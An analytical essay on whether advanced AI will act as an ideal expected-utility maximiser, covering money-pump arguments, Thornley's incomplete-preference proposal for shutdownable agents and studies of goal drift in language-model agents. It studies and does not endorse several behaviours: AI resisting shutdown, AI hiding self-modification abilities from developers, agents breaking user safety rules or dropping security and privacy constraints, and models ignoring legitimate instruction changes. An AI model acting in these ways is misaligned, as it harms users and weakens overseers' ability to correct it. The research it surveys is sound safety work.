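Morton is still unsure how Weirich would deal with people like Professor Procrastinate, though Morton doesn't name him. The best plan for an agent may be to do A now and B later, even though she won't in fact do B. Her failure to do B may be a mistake that she could easily correct but won't. If the professor has to decide as though he had corrected every mistake he can, Weirich's rules seem to require him to accept the invitation. Weirich could reply that the professor should count his future delay as one of the circumstances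 he faces now, but Weirich would then need to say when agents may treat their own correctable failings this way.

He concludes that there may be no rules for imperfect agents, and doesn't think this would be a disaster. He points out that hardly any philosophers expect to find rules for forming beliefs. We have principles for judging how strong evidence is, and vaguer ones for gathering it and deciding which hypotheses to take seriously. These are useful even though they don't add up to a procedure, and advice about decisions may be useful in the same way. A saver who has spent her money on six paydays in a row has good reason to lock it away, while one who has just got her first job may learn more by leaving it within reach for a month or two.

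## Whether advanced AI should be modelled as an ideal agent

People fall short of the ideal agent partly because they get tired, crave things and have little time to think. AI systems need not share these weaknesses, and developers can retrain a system that makes mistakes. Some researchers have therefore argued that the ideal agent will be a good model of advanced AI, even if it is a poor model of people.

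### The argument from exploitation

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro sketched the argument in 2008, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. The philosopher Adam Bales, who criticises it, breaks it into three premises:

1. An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
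3. Knowing that an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The first two premises imply that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, and so will act as if it maximises expected utility. The third gives us a reason to care about this conclusion. Bales uses "advanced AI" to mean systems that can handle creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks roughly as well as people.

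The second premise rests on how developers produce AI. They work hard to make systems capable, keep the ones that perform best, and are likely to use AI to improve AI. An agent that pays to end up back where it started is less capable than one that doesn't, so this process should remove such behaviour.

Bales rejects all three premises, starting with the first. Philosophers have constructed money pumps for agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but nobody has found one for continuity, the axiom that makes a small enough chance of disaster worth taking. Suppose an AI prefers A to B and B to C, and would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. If it also prefers A minus a penny to B, it must prefer A minus a penny to every such gamble. It would therefore pay a penny to remove any chance of C, whether 10% or one in a billion.

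This isn't a sure loss, though it may seem excessive, because the AI gets some protection for its penny. Bales imagines an AI designed to promote well-being that considers the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed price for any reduction in the chance of that outcome. It would not necessarily be easy to cheat. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider that he might be lying and that the £100 might do more good elsewhere.

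Defenders of the argument could drop continuity and use mathematical models of choice that don't require it, but these models rule out less behaviour. They could instead keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, an option Bales thinks is worth taking seriously. They would then need to support the assumption with something other than the threat of exploitation.

### What protection from exploitation is worth

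Some organisations with exploitable preferences survive fierce competition. Company boards, for example, often decide by majority vote. Suppose a board consists of Alice, Bob and Carol. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences, even though each member's own preferences can be transitive. Companies still use voting, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

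Bales argues that advanced AI might be in a similar position. To exploit an AI's preferences, someone has to know what they are, want to take advantage of them, and be able to offer the right trades. If the AI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Anyone who wants to take advantage of the AI might also do better by lying to it, threatening it or learning more than it knows about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect it from any of these.

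Complete protection also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into teaching the AI about finance, which might save it more money. It is also computationally intractable to maximise expected utility over finely described possibilities, or to always behave exactly as if one did. An AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to leave a preference cycle in place. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor that ranked A above B above C would pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor would be paying to make things worse.

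These considerations count against complete protection much more than against partial protection. Bales notes that an adversary might get hold of an AI's source code, which would make its preferences easier to exploit than a person's. Copies of a system would also share the same weaknesses. An AI that often trades with strangers might therefore lose the preference cycles that strangers are likely to find, and keep the rest.

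### The fruit trader

Bales argues that even if an AI acted as if it maximised expected utility, we could infer nothing about its behaviour from this alone. Suppose an agent with an apple pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It seems to have cyclic preferences and to have lost three pence.

But it may care about when it has each thing. Suppose it most wants a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. At each time, having the thing it most wants is worth 7 pence to it, and having either of the others is worth 5.

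| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all three swaps | Banana, 7 | Carrot, 7 | Apple, 7 | −3 | 18 |
| Keeps the apple | Apple, 5 | Apple, 5 | Apple, 7 | 0 | 17 |

By these values, the agent was right to make the swaps. We can justify any behaviour in this way by supposing that the agent assigns positive utility to doing exactly what it does and none to anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar construction in their result about inferring people's goals.

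The example is also a problem for the first premise. We can't say that the trader has been exploited unless we already know that it doesn't care when it has the banana. So we need to know something about what an AI wants, both to identify its losses and to predict its behaviour.

Bales's remedy is to limit the utility functions we attribute to AI. If we had reason to think that an AI valued every chess game it won, regardless of where or when, we might expect it to seek resources and avoid destruction so that it could win more games. This prediction is informative, but most of the information comes from the assumption about the AI's goal, not from the axioms. We might learn about such goals by studying how developers train current systems, or from a general argument that successful agents tend to have simple goals.

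Bales accepts the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will probably push AI closer to expected utility maximisation than it would otherwise be, especially in situations that it meets often or where others could easily exploit it. He doesn't claim that it will get very close, and he recommends using expected utility theory alongside other models, such as game theory.

### Keeping to a plan instead

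Pressure to avoid exploitation need not lead an agent to satisfy the axioms. In an example of the usual money pump for completeness, an agent has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. It starts with mint with chips, swaps it for pistachio, and then swaps the pistachio for plain mint. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a flavour it likes less than the one it started with.

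A resolute agent can escape the money pump by planning never to accept plain mint after giving up the chips. Its preferences are still incomplete, but it no longer loses anything. Elliott Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that money pumps therefore give an AI no reason to complete its preferences, if developers can train it to make plans and keep to them.

Johan Gustafsson replies to this kind of defence in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). According to Thornley, the reply assumes that an agent's preference between two options can't rationally depend on the past. This is essentially separability, and it does apply to the ice-cream case. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses that option over the other, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. So an agent that always refuses plain mint after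 giving up the chips, but otherwise chooses at random between mint and pistachio, has a preference that depends on its past.

Anyone who accepts separability will think resolute choice is irrational, but McClennen rejects separability. Thornley answers that an AI designer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because all that matters is whether the AI can keep to a plan. The same answer works for someone predicting what AI will be like. Even if resolute choice is irrational, competition will not remove it for that reason alone, since a resolute agent can avoid the loss.

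Developers might still end up with an AI that fills the gaps in its preferences. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does help predict how AI will behave. But an agent can escape this pump either by having complete preferences or by being resolute with incomplete ones, so the threat of exploitation doesn't determine which kind of agent an AI will resemble.

Resoluteness seems easier to accept here than in the case of Ulysses, because the agent only has to refuse a swap it was neutral about, whereas a resolute agent with cyclic preferences would have to refuse a swap it wanted.

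### Discounting without changes of plan

The axioms also leave open whether an AI's preferences would be stable over time. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) warn AI theorists not to assume stability just because economists' standard discounting formula guarantees it. They think a utility function that emerged unpredictably from an AI's code would almost certainly be inconsistent over time, because most ways of discounting are. This assumes that the process producing the function doesn't favour consistent ones. An AI modelled on human preferences might inherit our inconsistency.

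Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out which artificial agents would never change their plans because of discounting. They allowed an agent's discounting to change as it gets older. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t. It will keep to its plan in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

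d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent's later weights must be proportional to its original ones, so that the relative weight of any two future dates never changes.

Strotz found that if the weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that meets this condition. Agents whose weights don't depend only on delay can meet it too. For example, an agent that counts all rewards equally up to step 1,000 and ignores everything afterwards will never change its plan. But an agent that always considers only the present step and the next may change its plan constantly, because its horizon moves forward with each step.

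Suppose an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. The agent that looks two steps ahead sees at each step that the next reward is larger, so it waits forever. An exponential discounter whose weights fall by 10% per step collects 3/4 at step 3, because the reward at step 4 is then worth only 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72 to it. The agent with the short horizon can also avoid waiting forever if it predicts its own choices. If it predicts at step 2 that it would wait again at step 3, the next reward it would collect is beyond its horizon, so it takes the 2/3.

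Lattimore and Hutter also proved that an agent whose weights change very little will lose very little by its original standard, so rounding errors in a consistent agent do little harm. This makes the ideal more useful as an approximation. However, the limit on the loss depends on the sum of all the changes, and in some environments the loss nearly reaches that limit. Small changes could therefore matter to an agent that runs for a long time.

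An AI with inconsistent preferences might be able to repair them. Suppose it discounts hyperbolically, dividing each reward by 1 plus the delay in days. On Monday, it values 30 units on Wednesday at 10 and 16 units on Tuesday at 8, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, it would value them at 15 and 16, so it would take the 16. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that on Monday it could rewrite its formula to divide by 1 plus the delay plus the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday, the rewards would then still be worth 10 and 8, and it would wait. The rewrite satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition because the AI keeps Monday's weights.

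The AI might not change its utility function, though, because its developers may have prevented it from doing so, or because it may hide the ability until they can no longer control it. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that it could instead bind its future self, perhaps by making that self less intelligent and so more inclined to defer to the earlier plan.

### Whether an AI would keep its goals

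An AI that could rewrite its discounting could perhaps rewrite its other goals. Omohundro argued that it would usually want to preserve them. Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It has to judge this change by its current goal, so it has reason to reject it, because an AI that wanted thumbtacks would make fewer paperclips. The argument applies to almost any goal. People often lack this reason to keep their goals stable, since they may hope to acquire new interests.

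Omohundro allowed exceptions, and Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the one that involves other agents. They think an AI will usually have reason to change its utility function only if

- it expects the change to serve its present utility function
- it cares how other agents will treat it
- other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

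Suppose Alice will help the AI only if she expects a reward. She doesn't believe its promise to reward her, for the same reason that Hume's farmers couldn't rely on each other. Unlike the farmers, the AI could solve this problem by visibly giving itself a strong dislike of breaking promises. It would then reward Alice and still achieve its original goal better than it would have without her help. An AI might similarly make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would try to blackmail it.

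Such a change can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if he can't tell which it is. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will say when the castle is strong, so its silence will reveal a weak one. Suppose the AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 10 if the fields are raided. The honest AI loses 50 on average, while one that is known to lie loses 10.

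A series of sensible changes to an AI's goal can end up reversing it. An AI that wants paperclips might ally with one that wants thumbtacks, with both agreeing to value the two equally. If a third, more powerful AI then threatens them with war unless they start to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips, they may accept, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips by their new standard. The first AI now works against its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have made its first change conditional on never accepting a later change that was worse by its original standard. But this condition would make it a less trustworthy ally.

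The case for preserving goals is therefore strongest for an AI so powerful that it needn't care how others treat it, as Miller and colleagues accept. For an AI that depends on others, the case for changing its goals is plausible but limited. The AI has to convince others that its goals have really changed, when it would often do better by pretending to change them than by changing them. If others could verify that it keeps its plans, it could also make credible promises by being resolute, without changing its goals.

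Like the saver's reversal, none of these changes would violate the axioms, even if the AI ended up with a completely different goal.

### Departing from the ideal on purpose

Developers may also want an AI that is not an ideal agent. Thornley proposes giving AI incomplete preferences to stop it from resisting shutdown. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, can usually make more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist. Developers could try to give it exactly the goals they want, or a reliable aversion to resisting, but Thornley expects both to be difficult. He suggests training it to satisfy a simpler condition as a further line of defence.

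A "trajectory" is roughly the whole life of an AI, up to shutdown. Under the proposal, the AI has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. It might prefer making five paperclips in a day to making four in a day, but have no preference between either and making a million in a year. No improvement to one trajectory would make the AI prefer it to a trajectory of another length. The AI's preferences are therefore incomplete on a much larger scale than a typical person's.

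To train an AI to meet this condition, developers would give it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. It would then learn to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and his coauthors found that this worked well in some simple agents.

Outside training, almost every option leaves some chance of shutdown at each time, so the AI has to choose between gambles. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't pay to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. Someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream she gets from a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias it. In his example, an AI that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend some resources on resisting it:

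| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An AI that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. The AI in the proposal instead compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths, so it doesn't resist.

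Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, such an AI would act like an expected utility maximiser that was certain it couldn't affect when it would shut down. It could still make long-term investments, and its preferences would be complete over the options it actually faced. It would therefore depart from the ideal in quite a narrow way, though it would also violate independence.

The most serious objection is that an agent that doesn't care how likely it is to be shut down will be reckless. Suppose an AI that wants to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. It will make another $100 if it keeps running, and its chance of doing so is 99% if it works honestly but only 1% if it steals. Honest work has an expected value of $100 and theft an expected value of $3. But an AI that doesn't care about its chance of being shut down will steal, because theft yields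 a dollar more whether or not it keeps running.

Thornley replies that the AI will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike stealing. This is an advantage over an AI that resists shutdown, and is probably enough for petty theft. The reply is less reassuring if the reckless act does serious harm before anyone notices, because retraining can only prevent later acts.

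The AI might also arrange in advance for a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf if the AI later gets good news about how much money it can make. This would make long trajectories more likely when they are lucrative and so raise their average value, which the AI does care about. Thornley thinks this would seldom be a problem, because such arrangements require resources and developers can make them require more.

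The same pressures that push AI towards the ideal could work against Thornley's proposal. Some money pumps exploit agents that violate independence, and an AI that noticed this might try to change its own preferences. Thornley expects it to do so in the way that takes the least effort, which people would probably notice easily. So his proposal depends on someone watching for such changes, as well as on the AI's indifference to shutdown.

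## How stable the goals of language-model agents are

Omohundro expected an AI to protect its goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already had. Most AI agents in use today are language models (programs that generate text) connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Researchers have begun to test how well these agents keep to the goals people give them.

### A goal written in the context

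Training gives a language model general dispositions, such as following instructions, but its goal for a particular task usually comes from text. Whoever deploys the agent writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed at the start of the model's context. At each step the model reads this context, which also contains later messages and a record of its actions so far. It then generates an action, which becomes part of the context for the next step.

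A belief-desire-intention agent stores its intentions separately from its beliefs, whereas a simple language-model agent has only the text in its context. After a hundred steps, the sentence that states its goal may be one among thousands, most of which describe recent events. Software may also shorten a long context by summarising the older parts, and the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that this can silently erase a constraint. An agent that loses a constraint this way is like Ferrero's traveller who forgets about his flight.

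An instruction can lose influence even when it is still there to read. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built 103 scenarios in which a user sets a safety rule, discusses other things, and later returns to the task. For example, she might ask an agent to clean up her inbox but to get her approval before deleting anything. Nobody tries to mislead the agent. The table shows how often GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, finished the task but broke the rule:

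| | User repeats the rule | User doesn't repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long conversation | 1.0% | 12.4% |

So neither a long conversation nor an unrepeated rule led to violations on its own. Four other large models broke the rule in 9% to 10% of the long conversations where the user didn't repeat it, and one small model did so in 31%. Shen and colleagues suggest that a long context spreads the model's attention more thinly, so the rule has less influence.

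Even a small risk matters to an agent that works for a long time. If its chance of breaking the rule is at least ε at every opportunity, however well it has behaved so far, then its chance of breaking it at least once in n opportunities is at least

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε, the chance of a violation at each opportunity, is 1%, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent opportunities is 63%. Shen and colleagues reduced GPT-5.5's violations to zero with software that restates the relevant rule when a task resumes and checks each action before it takes effect. Like Ulysses's ropes, the check doesn't depend on what the agent is inclined to do at the time.

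Length isn't the only cause of breakdowns. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, every model had some runs that broke down. According to *The Horizon Gap*, these breakdowns weren't clearly connected to how full the context was.

### Trading stocks under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given at the start of a task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in a simulation where the agent manages a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt tells the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and no stock serves both goals. News articles and emails then press it towards the other goal, though they never instruct it to change. All four models, versions of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, drifted to some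 extent, but they drifted less when the prompt also told them to ignore the competing goal completely.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the last two both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. They measured drift at each step as

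drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T,

where S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and T is the total budget. An agent with $80 million in the right stocks and $20 million in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The score is 0 if everything is in the right stocks, 1 if everything is in the wrong ones, and 0.5 if the agent invests nothing. Because it depends only on the current portfolio, an agent that drifts can get back to zero.

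Menon and colleagues ran each experiment for 30 steps with each of ten random seeds, which determined the available stocks and the messages. When the goal was profit, all the newer models showed no drift or almost none. Only the older GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted substantially. In one run, its output identified the oil company Chevron as having the highest expected growth, but it bought shares in a wind turbine maker because the fund had been criticised over the environment.

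Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more steps. Several models that had resisted the emails continued the drift. The table compares this with two further tests. In one, the researchers rewrote the system prompt partway through a model's own run, changing the model's goal from maximising profits to minimising emissions. In the other, the system prompt and a user's message set opposite goals.

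| Model | Continuing the drifted run | Adopts the rewritten goal? | Follows the system prompt over the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Return to the right goal | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continues the drift | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually names the right goal, pursues it poorly | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually names the right goal, pursues it poorly | Yes | More often than without thinking |
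| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | No | Often |

How closely a model followed its system prompt was a poor guide to whether it would inherit goal drift from another model. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt in a direct conflict, yet it copied GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Most models also varied considerably from run to run.

Some models named the right goal but failed to pursue it. This also happened in an experiment where the system prompt told the agent to cut emissions until the fund fell below a threshold, and then to switch at once to maximising profits. Newer models consistently recognised when to switch. But when they took over a run from GPT-4o-mini, most put new money into profitable stocks and kept the low-emission stocks that the fund already owned. After 32 steps of cutting emissions, only GPT-5.1 consistently got its drift to zero within the ten steps allowed.

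Qwen3-235B made a similar mistake in one run. It wrote that profit was now the sole objective and called two low-emission stocks prime candidates for sale. It then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, although the system prompt included an instruction to reinvest its existing holdings.

Inherited drift was weaker in a second simulation, where the agent managed the queue in a hospital emergency room. It had to put insured patients first, while messages urged it to consider who was most ill. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over a run that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

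These experiments ended in February 2026, before the current generation of models. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested later systems, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents had to build 3D browser games from written specifications, which typically took two and a half to eight hours. In the logs, they rarely lost track of the goal. Even the best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the game worked as specified, so the agents must often have failed for other reasons. But nobody pressed them to build something else, and they didn't take over from a weaker model, so we can't infer that they would resist inherited drift.

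Results from such different tests are also hard to compare. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that evaluators still have no general criterion for whether an agent has kept its goal.

### When instructions conflict with training

In the trading simulation, drift might be a kind of forgetting or imitation. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found a pattern that neither explains well. They gave coding agents twelve programming tasks in a row and a constraint that favoured one value over another. One constraint, for example, was to save time by not rechecking users' credentials before sensitive operations. The code then included comments in favour of the opposing value. They ran each experiment ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1.

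GPT-5 mini followed the constraint against rechecking credentials at first, but by the ninth task it broke the constraint in every run. It showed no such trend when the constraint favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Haiku 4.5 similarly gave up constraints that opposed privacy much more readily than those that protected it. Grok Code Fast 1 gave up constraints that protected privacy more readily than those that opposed it, and told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

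The agents drifted more in one direction than the other, which suggests that training had given them fairly stable leanings and that the comments brought these out. If they had merely been losing track of their instructions, they should have drifted about equally in both directions. But Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety, in small and somewhat artificial projects. Some violations also occurred without any pressure, and a second scoring method suggested that these were mistakes rather than deliberate departures.

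The agents may have been right to change course. According to one comment, auditors had found a critical privacy violation and the legal department had banned the practice. A human programmer who read this might reasonably stop and ask her manager. If the comment was true, ignoring it would be like the stubbornness of Holton's thirsty man. The danger is that anyone who can edit the code can write such a comment, true or not.

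### Patience without an immediate reward

Researchers can look for temptation more directly by offering models the choices that tempt people, between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire to estimate models' hyperbolic discount rates, the k in Ainslie's formula. The models' rates were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If these rates are per day, $100 in thirty days is worth about $72 now to a typical person and at least $87 to one of the models.

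Language models' patience has not been very stable in tests. Reasoning step by step made a small model favour the present more but made a somewhat larger one more patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices didn't vary with the size and delay of the rewards in the regular way that standard theories of discounting require.

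Some answers didn't even make sense as means to an end. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the larger one about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the sum that could arrive in time in at least 95% of cases.

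None of this shows that models are tempted. The saver wants the coat because she could wear it this afternoon, whereas a model that chooses $20,000 never receives the money. The Berkeley experiment would also be hard to repeat with a model that remembers nothing between conversations, because "today" is only a word in its prompt. Its answers resemble advice about someone else's money more than choices about its own.

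### Inconsistent and systematic errors

The drift score averages over runs, so it can hide the important difference between an agent that drifts slightly in every run and one that usually does the right thing but occasionally fails completely. For example, an agent that always puts 20% of its money in the wrong stocks has an average drift of 0.2, and so does an agent that puts everything in the right stocks in four runs out of five and everything in the wrong ones in the fifth.

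Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by splitting an AI's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the AI's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts at the same task. They call the share of error that comes from variance the AI's error-incoherence. If we measure error by squared distance, the first trader has a bias² of 0.04 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has the same bias² and a variance of 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 80%.

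The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least thirty attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from inconsistency. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more inconsistent, though about as accurate on average. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest.

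Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they didn't test the newest models. They also accept that systematic error could dominate if developers train a system towards the wrong objective. Averaging many attempts reduced the inconsistency, but it can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting someone's email.

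Inconsistency can also arise within a single decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, they forced it to choose a move immediately and recorded which one it favoured. Over 1,276 decisions, the favoured move changed an average of six times per decision before the model settled. It typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, and the rest of the reasoning did not change the choice. When the written reasoning stated a choice, the model had nearly always settled well before that point.

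These changes happen while the model is still working out a single move, so they aren't preference reversals like those of the saver, who changes her mind between two dates. People also waver before they decide. But a model's written reasoning is evidently an incomplete record of how it chooses, so we should be careful about reading it as a statement of what the model judges best.

### Can a language model be tempted?

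GPT-4o-mini's drift from profit to wind power may have been temptation, a temporary reversal of preference, but we don't know whether the agent would have gone back. The pressure lasted until the end of the run, and once the agent had drifted it received messages praising the change. A fairer test would stop the emails and see whether the agent returned to profitable stocks without a reminder. The emails would also have to contain no new information relevant to the choice.

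Inherited drift fits the definition less well. When Qwen3-235B took over, it had no earlier choices of its own in that run to reverse. It continued the behavior recorded in its predecessor's history, regardless of its own instructions.

The most plausible example of akrasia is Qwen3-235B's failure to sell stocks that it had called prime candidates for sale. However, it gave a reason for keeping them, which suggests that it misunderstood its instructions. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but chose to move into it anyway. But they asked for these reports separately, so the model may not have been acting against any judgment it held when it chose its move.

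Weakness of will, in Holton's sense, requires a resolution. An instruction to completely ignore emissions resembles one, since the researchers who wrote it expected the agent to face contrary pressure. But an agent that departs from the instruction is disobeying the researchers rather than breaking its own resolution. A researcher could instead ask the agent to write its own policy for handling emails that apply such pressure, before any arrive. If the agent then dropped the policy as soon as an investor complained, that would be much closer to weakness of will.

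Most of these results have simpler explanations. One is pattern-matching, a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it finds in its context. Arike and colleagues found that this tendency and drift both increased as the context got longer. Pattern-matching also explains how a model can inherit drift from another model's record. Okcu and colleagues found that when they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the model tended to choose the move that the new text favoured. But pattern-matching doesn't explain why the coding agents drifted mainly in one direction. It also doesn't fit the inbox example well if the agent had asked for approval the first time, because copying its earlier behaviour would have led it to ask again.

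Another explanation is that the instructions were unclear. Menon and colleagues compared their prompt with an earlier version that didn't tell the agent to reinvest existing holdings. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini drifted under the earlier version but returned to the right goal under the clearer one. The change made little or no difference for most of the other models, so unclear instructions explain only some of the drift.

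A more basic doubt is whether the agent has any lasting preference to act against. After Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to favour low emissions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking wrote in one run that it had been doing the complete opposite of its mandate. Its earlier trades had followed the earlier prompt, so its apparent regret is no evidence that it had acted against an earlier preference. This differs from the saver's regret because the saver remembers wanting to save, while the model had only a new instruction and an old record that didn't match it.

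The coding experiments give some reason to think that models have lasting preferences, but that these come from training rather than the prompt. GPT-5 mini probably preferred security before anyone told it to skip the checks. If so, when it broke the constraint, it was more like someone returning to her principles after agreeing to do something she disapproves of than a saver giving in to the temptation to buy a coat.

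Arike and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that we may treat a complex system as having goals when this helps us predict what it will do. They avoid claims about what goes on inside models. By Dennett's standard, we would be justified in calling a model "tempted" if doing so predicted something that the simpler explanations don't, such as a return to the original goal once the pressure stops. So far, imitation, unclear instructions, trained values and the fading influence of old instructions explain the results at least as well as temptation does.

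### When stability is a fault

People who deploy an agent don't always want it to keep its goal. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with thinking turned off) kept maximising profits. They hadn't drifted from the original goal, but they had ignored a legitimate change of instructions.

Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist goal drift may also lack corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They add that an AI with a harmful goal is less dangerous if it can't pursue any goal steadily for long. Making agents better at keeping their goals would remove this accidental protection.

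The two demands can be compatible. GPT-5.1 kept its goal when emails argued against it and adopted a new one when the system prompt changed. It behaved as if its one stable aim was to follow its current system prompt, and an agent with that aim can be corrected by changing the prompt. But this was an easy test of corrigibility, because the new instruction completely replaced the old one and left the agent with no other goal by which to judge the change. Omohundro's argument applies to an agent that still has its old goal when people try to change that goal.
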